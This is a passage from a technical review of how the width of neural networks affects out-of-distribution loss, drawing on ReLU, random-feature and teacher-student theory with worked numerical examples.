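The calculation assumes that a wider network divides the training range into shorter pieces. Small networks seem to use nearly all their bends. Rocha and colleagues trained networks of twelve ReLU units on x², with between 5 and 150 training points, and counted the bends where the slope changed noticeably. The networks used 10 to 12 bends regardless of the number of points. The error still fell from 0.399 to 0.052 as the training points increased, mostly because the bends were in better places.

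In very wide networks, the data can limit the number of bends instead. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) considers two-layer ReLU networks with an extra linear term added to the output. Of the networks that pass exactly through a set of points, it studies those with the smallest sum of squared hidden and output weights, not counting biases or the linear term. Every such network follows the straight line through the first two points to the left of the second point, and the straight line through the last two points to the right of the second-to-last point.

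In the x² example, a smallest-weight network would therefore predict exactly the extended last piece. Once the network is wide enough to fit all the readings, adding units leaves that prediction unchanged. With noisy readings 0.1 apart, the expected squared error at x = 3 is 26.1 at both width 25 and width 25,000. Hanin does not prove that gradient descent finds smallest-weight networks, though he considers it plausible when training includes a very weak penalty on the weights.

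*Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli, 2021) analyses the training of very wide networks with one input, a penalty on the weights and a little random noise in each training step. As that noise shrinks towards zero, the trained function has at most three bends between neighbouring training inputs. With 21 readings, it would have at most 60 bends between the first and the last, even if the network had a million units. The function may still have more bends than it needs. One network in the paper, with 1,000 units, used two bends where one would have been enough.

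*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for networks with several inputs. The hidden units of an infinitely wide network line up along a finite number of directions, which depend on the training data. Many units then act as a single unit, so the effective width is much smaller than the number of units.

For classification with one input, the target can limit the number of straight pieces in the function a network learns. In *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) label each input by whether a network with r hidden units gives a positive output. They train a wider network on these labels with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With high probability, the trained network approaches a shape with at most 32r + 67 straight pieces, or 227 for r = 5,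 however many units it has. The proof requires unusually large starting weights in the hidden layer, and the trained network needs somewhat more than r hidden units to learn at all.

The size of the training steps also matters. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies regression on noisy readings. Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle where the training loss curves too sharply, because each step overshoots. Fitting every noisy reading requires such a sharp minimum. Qiao and colleagues prove that, for training to settle there, the step size would have to shrink roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of readings, whatever the network's width. In their experiments, larger steps gave smoother functions with fewer bends. However, their accuracy guarantee covers only the interior of the training range, and the slope at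 the edge determines the prediction at x = 3.

In the lazy regime, by contrast, the bends barely move during training, and a wider network uses more of them. Shevchenko and colleagues cite work in which such networks approach a smooth cubic curve through the data as they widen. Each bend becomes slighter, so the extra bends do not make the curve more jagged.

These results make it doubtful that the last piece keeps getting shorter as a network widens. Narrow networks should gain useful pieces as they widen, but beyond some width the number of pieces may depend on the data, the target or the step size rather than on width. A rise in OOD loss from this cause could then level off. None of the theorems is accompanied by measurements of OOD loss across widths, so they do not rule out a rise at moderate widths.

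### Sine units and modular addition

A periodic target is hard for ReLU units because it never becomes a straight line. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) compares two-layer ReLU networks with two-layer sine networks on such a target. The input is a list of m whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the correct answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 10, the list 7, 8, 9 has the sum 24 and the answer 4. The network receives only a count of how often each value occurs. It scores every possible answer and predicts the one with the highest score.

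Two sine units are enough to add lists of every length modulo p. If S is the sum, one unit can compute sin(2πS/p), and the other can use a hidden-layer bias to add a quarter turn to the angle, which gives cos(2πS/p). The output layer combines them into the score cos(2π(S − k)/p) for each answer k. That score is highest when S and k leave the same remainder on division by p. Without biases, two units are still enough for any single fixed list length.

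A ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) hidden units to be right on every list of length m. For p = 10 and m = 811, that is 67 units. If two list lengths leave different remainders when divided by p, no width makes the network right on every list of both lengths. This is because, without biases, multiplying the inputs by a positive factor multiplies every score by that factor, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. For example, with p = 10, the correct answers for a list of three ones and a list of four ones are 3 and 4, but the network gives both lists the same answer because their inputs differ only by a factor.

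Biases and enough width would remove this obstacle for any finite set of lengths, but the straight-line problem would remain. As a list of ones grows, each score eventually becomes a straight-line function of the list's length, so the same answer gets the highest score from then on, while the correct answer keeps cycling.

Huang and Li trained networks without biases on lists of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks were perfect at the training lengths and almost perfect on much longer lists. The ReLU networks did poorly even at the training lengths, and their accuracy soon fell to chance as the lists got longer. Adding biases made the sine networks more reliable on long lists.

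In another experiment, Huang and Li varied the width and tested the networks on new lists of the same length as the training lists. With the amount of data fixed, narrower networks were more accurate for both kinds of unit, as long as they were wide enough to train well. This is ordinary overfitting, because the test lists came from the training distribution.

Networks with sine units can extrapolate poorly even when the target looks periodic. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on sin(x² + y²) at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances up to 4. A sine unit in the first layer takes the sine of a weighted sum of x and y, while this target is the sine of a sum of squares. The sine networks' training loss was 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. At the new distances, their error was 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network, but always predicting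 0 would have done better, with an error of at most 1. The sine network with the lowest training loss was among the worst at the new distances.

### Giving the network the right inputs

A designer can also supply periodic structure through the inputs rather than through the units. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. The network had five hidden layers of 256 tanh units, whose outputs level off for large positive and negative inputs. With x as the input, the error was 0.3 percent on the training range and 155.9 percent outside it, which is worse than the error from always predicting 0. With the Fourier inputs sin x and cos x, the same network had an error of 0.3 percent on both ranges.

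The two Fourier inputs map every x to a point on a circle, and the ID and OOD ranges each cover that circle exactly once. If x is spread evenly over each range, the Fourier inputs have the same distribution in both, so the OOD loss equals the ID loss. This example is easy because one of the inputs is already the target.

Aguilar and colleagues assigned random labels to the positions in a sequence and repeated them after a fixed number of positions, the period. They trained a Transformer and two state-space models, Mamba and S4D, and tested them on later positions. With Fourier inputs whose period matched that of the labels, the average error on later positions was at most about 0.2 percent for every model and period. With the standard sinusoidal position code, which mixes many fixed frequencies, the models made no errors on the training positions, but for periods of 64, 256 and 512 they got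 about 98 to 99 percent of the later positions wrong, compared with 99.6 percent for guessing. When the models could adjust the frequencies, training did not reliably find the right one.

Fourier inputs with a slightly wrong frequency can improve the training fit but make extrapolation much worse. In a task with several periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues set the frequency 10 percent too low. The in-distribution (ID) error was 0.004, compared with 0.008 at the exact frequency, but the out-of-distribution (OOD) error rose from 0.008 to 0.258. Without Fourier inputs, the OOD error was 0.554. In a task with four interacting variables, supplying exact Fourier inputs for only some of them gave OOD errors of 0.503 to 0.599, worse than the 0.353 from supplying none. Where the ID and OOD losses move in opposite directions here, the cause is the change in inputs, not the network's width.

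Training data often cannot show which structure is right. A polynomial of degree nine matches sin x to within about 1.1 percent between −π and π but quickly diverges from it outside that range. Suppose two candidate curves differ by ε on the training range, as a root-mean-square average, and each reading has noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on n readings, including a comparison of validation losses inside the training range, can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) of picking the right curve, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and n = 100, this limit is 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing at random.

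Readings just outside the training range are more informative because the candidates' predictions have begun to differ there. In 300 trials on sin x, choosing the inputs by their error on a strip just outside the range picked the Fourier inputs every time. Cross-validation, which holds out readings from inside the range, picked them in 81.3 percent of trials.

Choosing the right inputs doesn't help if the model extrapolates incorrectly from them. For example, x² is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy data with x between 1 and 2, then tested them with x between 2 and 10. Linear regression on the logarithms had an OOD error of 3.2 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for a neural network given the same logarithms. Unlike the circle, the logarithm leaves the test inputs outside the training range, so the model still has to extrapolate.

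### Predictions that drift to a constant

The predictions of neural networks for images and text often approach a constant as inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. They measured the size of each shift by training a small model to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions came to a single constant, which was close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier, that best prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data.

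Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of trained networks. Each layer's weights respond strongly to a few directions in the previous layer's activity, and familiar inputs produce activity mostly along those directions. Unfamiliar inputs produce less activity along them, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When they set the activity in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases gave an output close to the best constant.

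Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Rocha and colleagues therefore limit their straight-line account to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers. A classifier's probabilities cannot grow without limit, and normalization layers rescale the activity inside a network, which keeps it bounded. But bounded outputs do not fully explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues also saw it in networks that predicted numerical rewards.

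The two accounts also describe different ways an input can depart from the training data. Going from x = 1 to x = 3 makes the input larger in a direction the network has already learned to use. Turning a photograph into a sketch changes which features are present but keeps the pixel values within their usual range. In a ReLU network without biases, the output changes exactly linearly with distance along any ray from the origin, but it can still be close to zero for an input that points in an unfamiliar direction.

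If a network's predictions drift towards a constant outside the training range, its out-of-distribution loss levels off near the loss of that constant prediction. If ten classes remain equally common after the shift, predicting 10 percent for each gives a log loss of about 2.3, while a confident wrong answer can give a much higher loss. With squared error, the corresponding limit is roughly the variance of the correct answers.

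Width may strengthen the drift of OOD predictions towards the constant. Kang and colleagues analyse deep ReLU networks that classify inputs into two groups, and they argue that greater depth and width make each layer respond to fewer directions, close to one in the extreme. Unfamiliar inputs would then lose more of their signal. The theorem's bound on the output has an explicit term for depth but not for width, and the experiments compare shifts of different sizes while holding the architecture fixed. They do not test whether widening alone strengthens the drift.

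## Random ReLU features when the input distribution changes

If training fits only the output weights of a two-layer ReLU network and leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values, one can calculate the network's loss on both distributions at every width. This is the limit of the lazy regime. Each hidden unit's output is a fixed feature of the input, so training is linear regression on H features, where H is the number of hidden units.

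### What one extra feature does to each loss

Random ReLU units overlap heavily because many respond to the same inputs. Replacing the units with H suitable linear combinations of them does not change the predictions of unpenalised regression. One can always choose combinations that are uncorrelated in training, meaning the average product of any two is zero.

Let λ be the mean square of one such feature in training and μ its mean square after the shift. Four assumptions keep the algebra short:

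- The features stay uncorrelated after the shift.
- The correct answer is a weighted sum of features, with the same weights before and after the shift.
- Each training answer also contains independent noise with variance σ².
- The n training examples far outnumber the fitted features.

The losses below are excess losses, which leave out the noise that no model could predict.

If the network lacks a feature whose true weight is w, the missing term adds λw² to the ID loss and μw² to the OOD loss. Fitting the feature removes that error, but the network must estimate w from noisy examples. The variance of a least-squares estimate is σ² divided by the sum of the feature's squared values, which is about nλ. Multiplying σ²/(nλ) by the feature's mean square gives the loss from the estimation error, σ²/n in training and σ²μ/(nλ) after the shift. Fitting the feature therefore has these effects:

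change in ID loss = σ²/n − λw²

change in OOD loss = σ²μ/(nλ) − μw² = (μ/λ) × (change in ID loss)

Adding a single feature moves the loss on the training distribution and the loss on the shifted distribution in the same direction. The two losses can move in opposite directions only when widening adds several features, some that lower the loss and some that raise it, because the shift multiplies each feature's effect on the loss by that feature's ratio μ/λ.

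### Two features that separate the losses

Suppose σ²/n = 0.01 and widening adds two features. Feature A has λ = μ = 1 and true weight 1. Feature B has λ = 0.001, μ = 1 and true weight 0, so it varies little in training and a lot after the shift, and it does not affect the target.

| | ID excess loss | OOD excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature fitted | 1 | 1 |
| From estimating A's weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |
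| From estimating B's weight | 0.01 | 10 |
| Both features fitted | 0.02 | 10.01 |

The ID loss falls from 1 to 0.02 while the OOD loss rises from 1 to 10.01. The estimate of B's weight has a standard deviation of about 3.2, which barely matters in training because B is almost always close to zero there.

Adding a third feature, C, reproduces the whole width pattern, in which both losses fall at first and then the OOD loss rises while the ID loss keeps falling. Let C have λ = μ = 1 and true weight 0.5, and suppose that as the network widens it fits no features, then A alone, then all three. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, the ID loss goes from 1.25 to 0.26 to 0.03, and the OOD loss goes from 1.25 to 0.26 to 10.02. Until the network fits C, C adds noise to the estimate of A's weight, but too little to change these rounded figures.

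The rise in OOD loss comes entirely from estimation error, so more data shrinks it. With a thousand times as many examples, the OOD loss after fitting A and B would be about 0.01. By contrast, the straight-line error at x = 3 in the earlier example remains no matter how many exact readings the network trains on.

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give an exact version for linear regression on Gaussian inputs. If k features generate the answer and the model fits all of them, the expected excess loss after the shift is

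σ²/(n − k − 1) × (sum of μ/λ over the k features),

provided that n is greater than k + 1. The features need not stay uncorrelated after the shift. For A and B with 100 examples and σ² = 1, the formula gives an ID loss of 2/97, or 0.021, and an OOD loss of 1001/97, or 10.3, close to the approximate values.

The exact formula also predicts the double-descent peak. With 100 examples and 90 features, the factor in front is σ²/9 rather than about σ²/100, and it grows without limit as k approaches n − 1. Every feature's contribution grows by the same factor, so the peak appears on both distributions.

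### Where weak features come from

A ReLU unit that bends near the edge of the training data is a natural example of a feature like B. If the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the unit max(0, x − 0.9) has a mean square of about 0.00017. If the shift moves every input to x = 3, the unit's output is 2.1 and its square is 4.41, so μ/λ is about 26,000. Noise in the last readings of the x² example has a large effect at x = 3 for the same reason.

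Such a weak feature is more dangerous than an idle unit because it varies just enough in training for the regression to use it to fit noise. A fit that chooses the smallest possible weights gives an idle unit an output weight of zero.

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, discourages this. For A and B, a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights cuts B's contribution to the OOD loss from 10 to about 0.08 while shrinking A's weight by only 1 percent. The total OOD loss drops from 10.01 to about 0.09, and the ID loss also falls, from 0.02 to 0.01. In this example, the damage comes from fitting the extra feature without a penalty, and a wide network with a suitable penalty avoids most of it.

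### When hidden units outnumber examples

The variance formula requires more examples than fitted features. Modern networks usually have more units than examples, which puts them past the interpolation threshold, and there the theory mostly predicts that widening lowers the loss on the changed input distribution.

Tripuraneni and colleagues calculate the losses of random-feature networks as the number of examples n, the number of inputs d and the hidden width H all grow in fixed proportion. The inputs are Gaussian before and after the shift. The target is a noisy linear function whose weights have the same typical size in every direction. A nonlinear target would change the results little, because in this limit a random-feature network can learn only the linear part of it.

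They call a shift hard if it moves variance from directions in which the inputs varied a lot during training to directions in which they varied little. An easy shift does the opposite. For shifts that preserve the inputs' total variance, their shorter paper, *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, proves that widening has these effects:

- The bias never increases, at any width.
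- Past the threshold at H = n, the variance never increases either, if there is no ridge penalty.
- Past the threshold, the gap between the loss on a harder shift and the loss on an easier one never grows.
- Past the threshold, the OOD loss is a straight-line function of the ID loss. The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one.

Together, the first two results rule out the width pattern once this network has more units than examples, because widening it further cannot raise the OOD loss. On a hard shift, the OOD loss falls at least as much as the ID loss.

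Wide random networks avoid the problem in the A and B example because their nonlinearity acts as a ridge penalty. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that, when the total variance stays the same, an infinitely wide random-feature network has the same error as linear ridge regression on the raw inputs. The equivalent penalty is the sum of one part chosen by the designer and another that depends only on the activation function. For ReLU units and inputs of unit variance, the second part is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36 in the paper's units.

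The assumptions exclude some of the shifts most likely to cause trouble, such as the move to x = 3 in the x² example. In the Gaussian model, the shift changes only how a large number of inputs are spread, and the target is linear, so a network with the correct linear part is correct everywhere. The theorems therefore cover the estimation error from noise and random units, but not the error from extending a curved target with a straight line.

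### A change of scale that makes width harmful

In one case covered by the same theory, widening past the threshold raises the OOD loss. This case requires an activation function whose response changes with the size of its input.

Tripuraneni and colleagues used the function x·exp(−x²), which rises near zero and then falls back. They trained on inputs of variance 1 and tested on inputs of variance 0.25. The smaller inputs stay in the steep part of the function, so the linear part of each unit's response is about 2.8 times as strong after the shift. Output weights that suit the training inputs then make the predictions too large.

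Let p be the fraction of the true linear weight that the network has learned in some direction, averaged over random draws. It rises from 0 towards 1 as the network widens. Relative to the size of the correct answer, the squared bias is (1 − p)² on the training distribution and (1 − 2.8p)² after the shift. As p rises from 0 to 0.35, the squared bias after the shift falls from 1 to almost 0, because the network has learned too little of the weight but responds too strongly to the shifted inputs, and these two errors cancel out. As p rises from 0.35 to 0.7, the squared bias after the shift climbs back to about 0.9, while the squared bias on the training distribution falls from 0.42 to 0.09.

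In the published calculation with a fixed ridge penalty, this bias grew fast enough to raise the total OOD error at widths past the threshold. Choosing the penalty at each width to minimise the OOD error removed the rise, but this requires labelled data from the new distribution.

For ReLU, the results on bias and variance hold even when the shift changes the inputs' total variance, because a ReLU unit's linear response is equally strong at every input scale.

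### Harmless and harmful shifts

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) examines which shifts hurt a linear model that fits its noisy training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. As in the λ and μ formula, it weights each direction's share of the variance by the ratio of the input variance in that direction after the shift to the input variance before. With more dimensions than examples, however, the shares differ between strong and weak directions.

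Suppose the inputs have k strong directions and D weak ones of equal variance, with D much larger than n. The shift multiplies the variance of the strong directions by α and that of the weak ones by β. The variance part of the loss is then of the order of

σ²(αk/n + βn/D).

The regression estimates the strong directions well, and each adds about σ²/n to the prediction error. It spreads the remaining noise over the weak directions. The more weak directions there are, the less that noise affects a new prediction.

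The same shift can therefore be beneficial or malignant, in the paper's terms, depending on the number of dimensions. For example, when σ² = 1, k = 10 and n = 1,000, a shift that doubles the strong variances and halves the weak ones lowers the expression from 0.11 to 0.07 if there are 10,000 weak directions, but raises it from 0.011 to about 0.02 if there are a million. The loss after the shift is still lower with a million weak directions than with 10,000. The dimension in this theory is the number of inputs, so the result applies to hidden width only by analogy.

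*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the shift not rotate the directions. It proves that a ridge model which overfits harmlessly before the shift still does so afterwards if the variance in the strong directions does not grow too much relative to training, and the overall variance in the weak directions stays similar to or below its training level. How the variance is distributed among the weak directions after the shift does not matter.

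If the shift adds a lot of variance in the weak directions, as it does to feature B, the guarantee fails. Tang and colleagues construct cases in which the excess loss of ridge regression shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Principal component regression, which discards the weak directions before fitting, achieves a rate of 1/n if the true signal lies mostly in the strong ones. Ignoring constants, these rates give excess losses of 0.01 and 0.0001 with 10,000 examples. In the A and B example, discarding B leaves a loss of 0.01 on both distributions. If B had a large true weight, discarding it would remove signal that matters after the shift.

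A change in the variances can also reduce the estimation error from every feature. If each feature has twice the variance in training that it has afterwards, μ/λ is always one half and the shift halves the estimation error. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) proves a related result for transferring a model between datasets and calls this kind of change a "free-lunch" covariate shift.

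### An OOD loss that more data does not remove

In the A and B example, both losses fall to zero with enough data. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies random ReLU networks whose ID excess loss goes to zero as the amount of data grows but whose OOD excess loss does not.

The network has at least as many hidden units as inputs, and it fits every noisy training answer exactly with the smallest possible output weights. The shift adds a random displacement to each input. This displacement is independent of the input and can be about as large as the input's variation. The OOD loss is the highest average loss under any displacement distribution the assumptions allow.

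The network stores much of the training noise in weak directions that differ from one example to the next. A new input from the training distribution has only a small component along those directions, so the stored noise hardly affects its prediction. Shifting the input distribution increases the variation along the weak directions, and the stored noise then affects the output. In this theory, the input dimension must grow with the number of examples, so new weak directions keep appearing and the OOD loss cannot fall to zero.

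For d inputs and H hidden units, Hao and colleagues prove that the OOD excess loss is at least a constant times

σ²τ(d/H + s),

where τ measures the strength of the shift and s is the weak directions' share of the inputs' total variance. Widening reduces the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. The matching upper bound also contains d/H, along with terms that do not depend on width, one of which reflects how steeply the target changes.

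These bounds suggest that wider networks have lower OOD loss, but they do not prove that every increase in width lowers it, because the constants in the lower and upper bounds differ. They do guarantee a benefit from averaging two networks with independently drawn hidden units. That benefit shrinks as H grows relative to d, as we would expect if averaging and widening both reduce the variation from the random units.

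Hao and colleagues simulated networks with 200 to 1,200 random units, using 40 training examples with 40 inputs each. The OOD loss fell as the networks widened, for both a linear and a nonlinear target. These simulations are far from meeting the theorem's conditions, which for 40 examples require at least 40⁴, or 2.56 million, inputs per example. Even the narrowest network had five times as many units as examples, so every network was past the interpolation threshold, where the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues also predicts that OOD loss falls with width.

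### The peak near the interpolation threshold

The random-feature model behaves differently when it has fewer units (H) than examples (n), which is where many width sweeps begin. Tripuraneni and colleagues plotted their exact losses for random ReLU units, using twice as many examples as input dimensions and a noise variance of 0.1. The error peaked near H = n at every strength of shift. Simulations with 512 input dimensions agreed well with the theory.

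The table gives values of their formula for one hard shift, without a ridge penalty. In training, a third of the directions have variance 2 and the rest have variance 0.5. After the shift, these variances become 1/3 and 4/3. Always predicting zero would give a loss of 1 on either distribution. The widths in the first column are for 1,000 training examples.

| Hidden units | ID excess loss | OOD excess loss |
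|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 300 | 0.81 | 1.14 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| 900 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | no finite value | no finite value |
| 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Between 100 and 300 units, the ID loss falls while the OOD loss rises. An experimenter who stopped at 300 units could conclude that widening improves fit but reduces robustness. At 2,000 units, both losses are well below their values at 300, and they keep falling after that. From the threshold onwards, each drop of 0.1 in the ID loss comes with a drop of about 0.12 in the OOD loss.

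Variance causes the early rise. Between 100 and 300 units, the bias after the shift falls from 0.82 to 0.52, but the variance grows by more. Part of that variance comes from the random draw of the hidden units. With few units, each one mixes strong and weak directions, so a fit to the strong directions also puts unwanted weight on the weak ones, which the shift then amplifies. The unwanted weights differ from draw to draw, so averaging networks with different random units would reduce this part of the error.

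When the sweep continues to 900 units, loss rises sharply on both distributions. Distinguishing this peak from a lasting increase requires testing widths several times larger than the number of training examples.

Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also varied the width of a random ReLU network, using 1,000 training inputs drawn from a statistical model of small photographs. The ID squared error and what they call OOD risk both peaked near the interpolation threshold. OOD risk is low when the network is confident on familiar inputs and uncertain on unfamiliar ones. It differs from OOD loss because the unfamiliar inputs belong to classes absent from training and so have no correct label. For a linear classifier that uses p features and n examples, they prove that this risk becomes infinite when p is within one of n. The peak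 therefore affects confidence as well as accuracy, but these results give no evidence about prediction errors under covariate shift.

A ridge penalty lowers the peak, and tuning the penalty at each width can remove it from the ID loss, which makes a temporary OOD rise harder to recognise. Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned the penalty in two ways, with a noise variance of 1. The OOD loss never rose with width when they minimised the error after the shift. But when they minimised the error on the training distribution, as someone without data from the new distribution would have to, the OOD loss still rose and then fell for sufficiently hard shifts. In narrow networks, the best penalty for the training distribution was far too weak for the shifted one, but the two best penalties converged as the networks became very wide. The remaining peak was no longer at the interpolation threshold, so the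 number of training examples could not be used to predict where the rise would end.

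## Student networks wider than the network that made the data

The hidden units of a random-feature network stay fixed, so widening it only gives the regression more features to combine. When training also changes the hidden units, an extra unit can copy a useful one, fit noise or do nothing. It is usually hard to tell which, because nobody knows how many units the task requires. Teacher-student experiments avoid this problem by using a small network with fixed weights, the teacher, to label random inputs. A second network, the student, then learns from those examples. If the teacher has M hidden units and the student has H, the student has H − M surplus units, and the experimenter can compare every student unit with every teacher unit. The teacher-student studies below draw their test inputs from the training distribution, so they measure only ID loss.

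### Surplus units and noisy labels

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), Goldt, Advani and colleagues analysed students with many inputs and few hidden units. The inputs were Gaussian, and the teacher's outputs contained noise of variance σ². They trained the students with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), updating the weights after each new example with a constant step size η.

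They first trained only the hidden weights and fixed every output weight at 1. For units with an S-shaped activation and a small step size, the final ID loss is approximately

(σ²η/2π) · (H − M + M/√3).

With a four-unit teacher, the second factor is 2.3 for a student of four units, 6.3 for eight and 14.3 for sixteen. Quadrupling the student's width therefore multiplies the loss by about six. Each surplus unit adds about 1.7 times as much loss as a unit that matches part of the teacher.

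A surplus unit in the student has no teacher unit to match, so its ideal weights are zero. Each noisy label pushes the weights away from zero, and with a constant step size they keep fluctuating. The unit then adds a small random function of the input to the student's output. Without label noise, the loss falls to zero even with surplus units.

Goldt and colleagues repeated the analysis with linear units, where extra units add no new functions, and the loss still grew with width, so the damage does not come from the wider student's ability to represent more functions. In experiments with ReLU units, the loss grew in proportion to the number of surplus units, even though every unit overlapped with part of the teacher and so none was purely surplus. Weight decay did not improve any student that had surplus units. When the step size shrank as 1/H, the loss rose more slowly with width and eventually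 levelled off. However, when the training set was small and the student reused its examples, the best students were wider than the teacher.

Training the output weights as well changed the effect of width. With S-shaped units, the loss now fell as the student widened. In a student of five units learning from a teacher of two, two student units copied the first teacher unit and three copied the second. Each group's output weights added up to roughly the output weight of the teacher unit it copied, so the student was averaging several noisy estimates of each teacher unit. For a one-unit teacher and a small step size, the loss is inversely proportional to the student's width.

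For ReLU and linear students with both layers trained, the loss stayed level as the width grew. Goldt and colleagues suggest that these students cannot average in the same way because their units do not correspond to individual teacher units. A linear student could still benefit from width if its output weights were fixed at 1/H instead of 1. Smaller output weights make the updates to the hidden weights smaller, which reduces the noise in those weights.

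We can only infer how a shift would affect these students. A surplus S-shaped unit with small weights responds almost linearly, so tripling the variance of the inputs in every direction would roughly triple the error it adds. As width increases, the OOD loss would rise faster than the ID loss, but both would rise, as in ordinary overfitting. In the averaging student, each copy still approximates its teacher unit on the new inputs, so width would probably keep helping after a moderate covariate shift.

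### Units that leave the data behind

A student unit can go wrong even when the labels contain no noise. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained students on such labels and counted a fit as successful only if the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. Many students failed, even when they had enough units to copy the teacher exactly.

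Some failed students had ReLU units whose bends lay outside the data, so every training input fell on the same side of the bend. Such a unit is linear across the training data if the inputs fall on its active side. If they fall on its inactive side, the unit outputs zero on every training example but becomes active beyond the data.

Sandbrink and colleagues studied this in the smallest possible case, with one teacher unit and one student unit. When the student unit initially pointed in a very different direction from the teacher unit, training turned it further away and moved its bend outside the range of the data. In a calculation with unlimited Gaussian data and the output weight always set to its best value, however, the unit eventually turned back, because some inputs always lie beyond the bend.

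Other students failed with all their bends inside the data. When the teacher had two units with output weights of opposite sign, both student units could converge to the same teacher unit, leaving the other unmatched. In larger networks, this failure was more common when the teacher's units pointed in very different directions. When the teacher's units were similar, the bends of student units more often moved outside the data. Raising the learning rate of the output weights, or lowering that of the hidden biases, increased the success rate for every type of teacher.

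Here training moved the units out of the data, whereas the idle units in the earlier examples stayed where their random starting weights put them. A student with many surplus units could match the teacher perfectly on the data and still have several units outside it, each adding an error there. Sandbrink and colleagues did not test their students outside the data, so a rise in OOD loss with width is an inference from where the units end up. Weight decay would limit any such rise.

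### How training makes irrelevant weights uneven

Even without label noise or stranded units, a wide student can learn to respond to parts of the input that don't affect the answer. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study this in networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In the simplest version, the teacher's answer depends on only one direction of the input. The student averages the outputs of its H hidden units, each multiplied by an output weight, and SGD uses each example once.

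Demir and Doğan split each unit's hidden weights into a part aligned with the teacher's direction and a remainder at right angles to it. Only the aligned part carries information about the answer. The remainder starts out random and has little effect on the student's output at first, because the remainders of different units are nearly independent and mostly average out.

Training changes this. For each example, let g be the irrelevant part of the input. The remainder of unit i changes by

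−(η/H) · vᵢ · g,

where vᵢ is the student's error times the unit's output weight times the slope of its activation. The direction g is random and favours no irrelevant input over another, but all the units move along the same g at the same moment. The values vᵢ are also related to one another, because they share the same error and because both the error and the slopes depend on the example's position along the teacher's direction. Part of this relation persists from one example to the next, so the remainders gradually become correlated across units.

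The correlation appears in the table of dot products between the units' remainders. The eigenvalues of this table measure how much variation the units share, and they form a continuous band if the remainders are independent. After training, a few eigenvalues are far above the band. In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 ReLU units, the largest averaged 63.3 over five runs, while the band's upper edge was 4 at the start of training. The shared component with this eigenvalue held about 5.5 percent of the remainders' total variance, but its variance was 40 percent as large as that of the aligned parts. When Demir and Doğan halved the sizes of the network and the input together, the eigenvalue also halved, so each unit's share stayed about the same.

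A rough calculation shows why a small shared component matters. The average of 1,000 independent quantities with variance 1 has a variance of 0.001. If the units carried the largest component equally, their average would have a variance of about 0.063, or about 60 times as much. The real effect depends on the output weights and the slopes of the activations. Demir and Doğan derive that the expected squared error of an approximate version of the student is the sum of a bias, an ordinary variance and an extra variance from the shared components. The extra variance is never negative, and it is zero when there are no shared components.

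They also prove that, in the limit of large networks, only the mean and covariance of the remainder's updates affect the ID loss, so replacing the updates with random noise that has the same mean and covariance gives the same learning curve. The proof requires a smooth, bounded activation, so it does not cover ReLU.

To test whether training the remainder does harm, Demir and Doğan froze the remainder's direction in each unit of a ReLU student with 300 inputs and 300 units. They still trained the remainder's length, the aligned part and the output weights. The frozen student reached a lower ID loss than one trained normally. The aligned parts grew at similar rates in both students, so the lower loss did not come from learning the teacher's direction faster. But normal training also lengthened the remainders, which freezing mostly prevented, so the experiment does not show that the missing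 correlations caused the whole improvement.

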